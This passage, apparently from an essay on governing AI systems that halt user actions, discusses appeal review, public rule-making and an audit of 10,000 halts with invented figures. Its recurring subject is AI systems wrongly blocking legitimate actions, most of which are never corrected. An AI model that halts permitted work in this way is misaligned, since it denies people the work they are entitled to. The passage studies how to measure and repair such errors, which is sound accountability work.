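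With that entry, a laboratory whose work stops on 18 May knows what happened. Advance notice would sometimes help attackers, who could hurry to finish before the change. In that case, the provider can publish the entry on the day the change takes effect and explain the delay.

### When review is only theatre

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* says a second look must be "more than theatrical". A company can gain the public's trust with an appeal form, a review board and a published policy that change almost nothing. The paper cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate to people in China, though fair treatment had a larger effect. So people's satisfaction with a process is weak evidence that it works.

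The paper's main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board publishes reasoned opinions and has made the company more open. But it depends on Meta to give it information and act on its decisions, which limits its independence.

According to the paper, a review must meet several conditions to be more than a show. The provider should not choose which cases the reviewer may hear, and the reviewer needs a guaranteed right to see the record. Silence should not count as a rejection. A public register should list appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed, so that anyone can check whether the reviews had an effect.

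The paper argues that even these measures are not fully sufficient, because good procedure can justify how a company applies its rules but not why a private company should be the one to write them. For the most important systems, it calls for a legislature, regulator or recognised professional body to adopt the rules in public. That would suit a rule about competitors or political groups, where the provider's own interests or opinions are in question.

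The defence dispute exposes a weakness in this proposal. A government that writes the rules can also use them against a company that criticises it, and the California court found that this government had done so. Public rules therefore need safeguards against the officials in charge, such as open procedures and courts that can strike a rule down. Legislatures are also far too slow to manage a classifier that needs weekly updates, so public bodies can realistically set only the general limits.

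### An audit of 10,000 halts

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people complain about. To find the rest, an auditor has to look at halts that nobody appealed. The following figures are invented.

Over three months, an AI system halts 10,000 actions. Users appeal 100 of these halts, and the reviewers overturn 40. The auditor takes a random sample of 400 from the other 9,900, has people check each one against the rule, and finds that 24 were wrong, or 6% (95% interval about 4% to 9%).

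The calculation then goes as follows:

1. If 6% of the 9,900 unappealed halts were wrong, that makes 594 errors.
2. Adding the 40 that the reviewers found gives 634 errors in total.
3. Appeals therefore caught 40 of 634, or about one error in sixteen.

The interval implies that appeals caught between one in 23 and one in 11 errors, so most people whom the system wrongly stopped never got a correction.

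The provider could report that reviewers overturned 40% of appealed halts, that they overturned 0.4% of all halts, or that about 6.3% of all halts were wrong. All three figures are correct, but only the last is an estimate of how often the system makes mistakes, and the provider needs the sample to calculate it.

At 15 minutes a case, checking 400 halts would take 100 hours, which a large provider could manage. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of halts, because a random 400 from a million would give almost the same precision.

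The sample can miss rare but serious halts. If 50 of the 9,900 were account suspensions, a random sample would include about two, so the auditor should check all 50 separately. The reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 3% of correct halts as errors, about 12 of the 24 errors they report are their own mistakes, and the system's true error rate is nearer 3%. Two reviewers should judge each case independently, and the auditor should mix in some actions that the system allowed, so that the reviewers don't know which ones it stopped.

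### Why a low overturn rate proves nothing

Suppose three other providers each halt 10,000 actions, receive 100 appeals and overturn two of them:

| Provider | Wrong halts | Who appeals | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Mostly people whom the system stopped correctly | Read each case carefully |
| B | 600 | Mostly spammers, because honest users give up | Read each case carefully |
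| C | 600 | Mostly people whom the system stopped wrongly | Reject nearly everything |

A, B and C can all report an overturn rate of 2%, but only A deserves credit for it. An auditor who sampled unappealed halts would find that B and C make far more mistakes than A, but would have to reread the rejected appeals to tell B from C. B needs an easier way to appeal, whereas C needs new reviewers.

A high overturn rate is just as hard to interpret, since it may mean the system is careless or the reviewers are honest. The overturn rates that Anthropic and the social media platforms publish have the same limitation. If managers treat a low rate as a target, reviewers can meet it by confirming more halts.

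A provider should therefore publish the results of the random sample next to its appeals figures, with the interval and a breakdown by type of halt. A breakdown by type of customer would also help show whether complaints like Heartland's are part of a pattern. Somebody other than the provider should choose the auditor, who should be able to publish its findings without the provider's permission.

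The audit should also lead to repairs. Suppose 15 of the 24 wrong halts came from one filter, and the provider corrects it. Three months later, the auditor finds eight wrong halts in a new sample of 400, or 2%, with an interval from about 1% to 4%. The system has probably improved. But a provider can also reduce wrong halts by halting fewer actions overall, so the auditor should count the dangerous actions in a sample of those the filter now allows.
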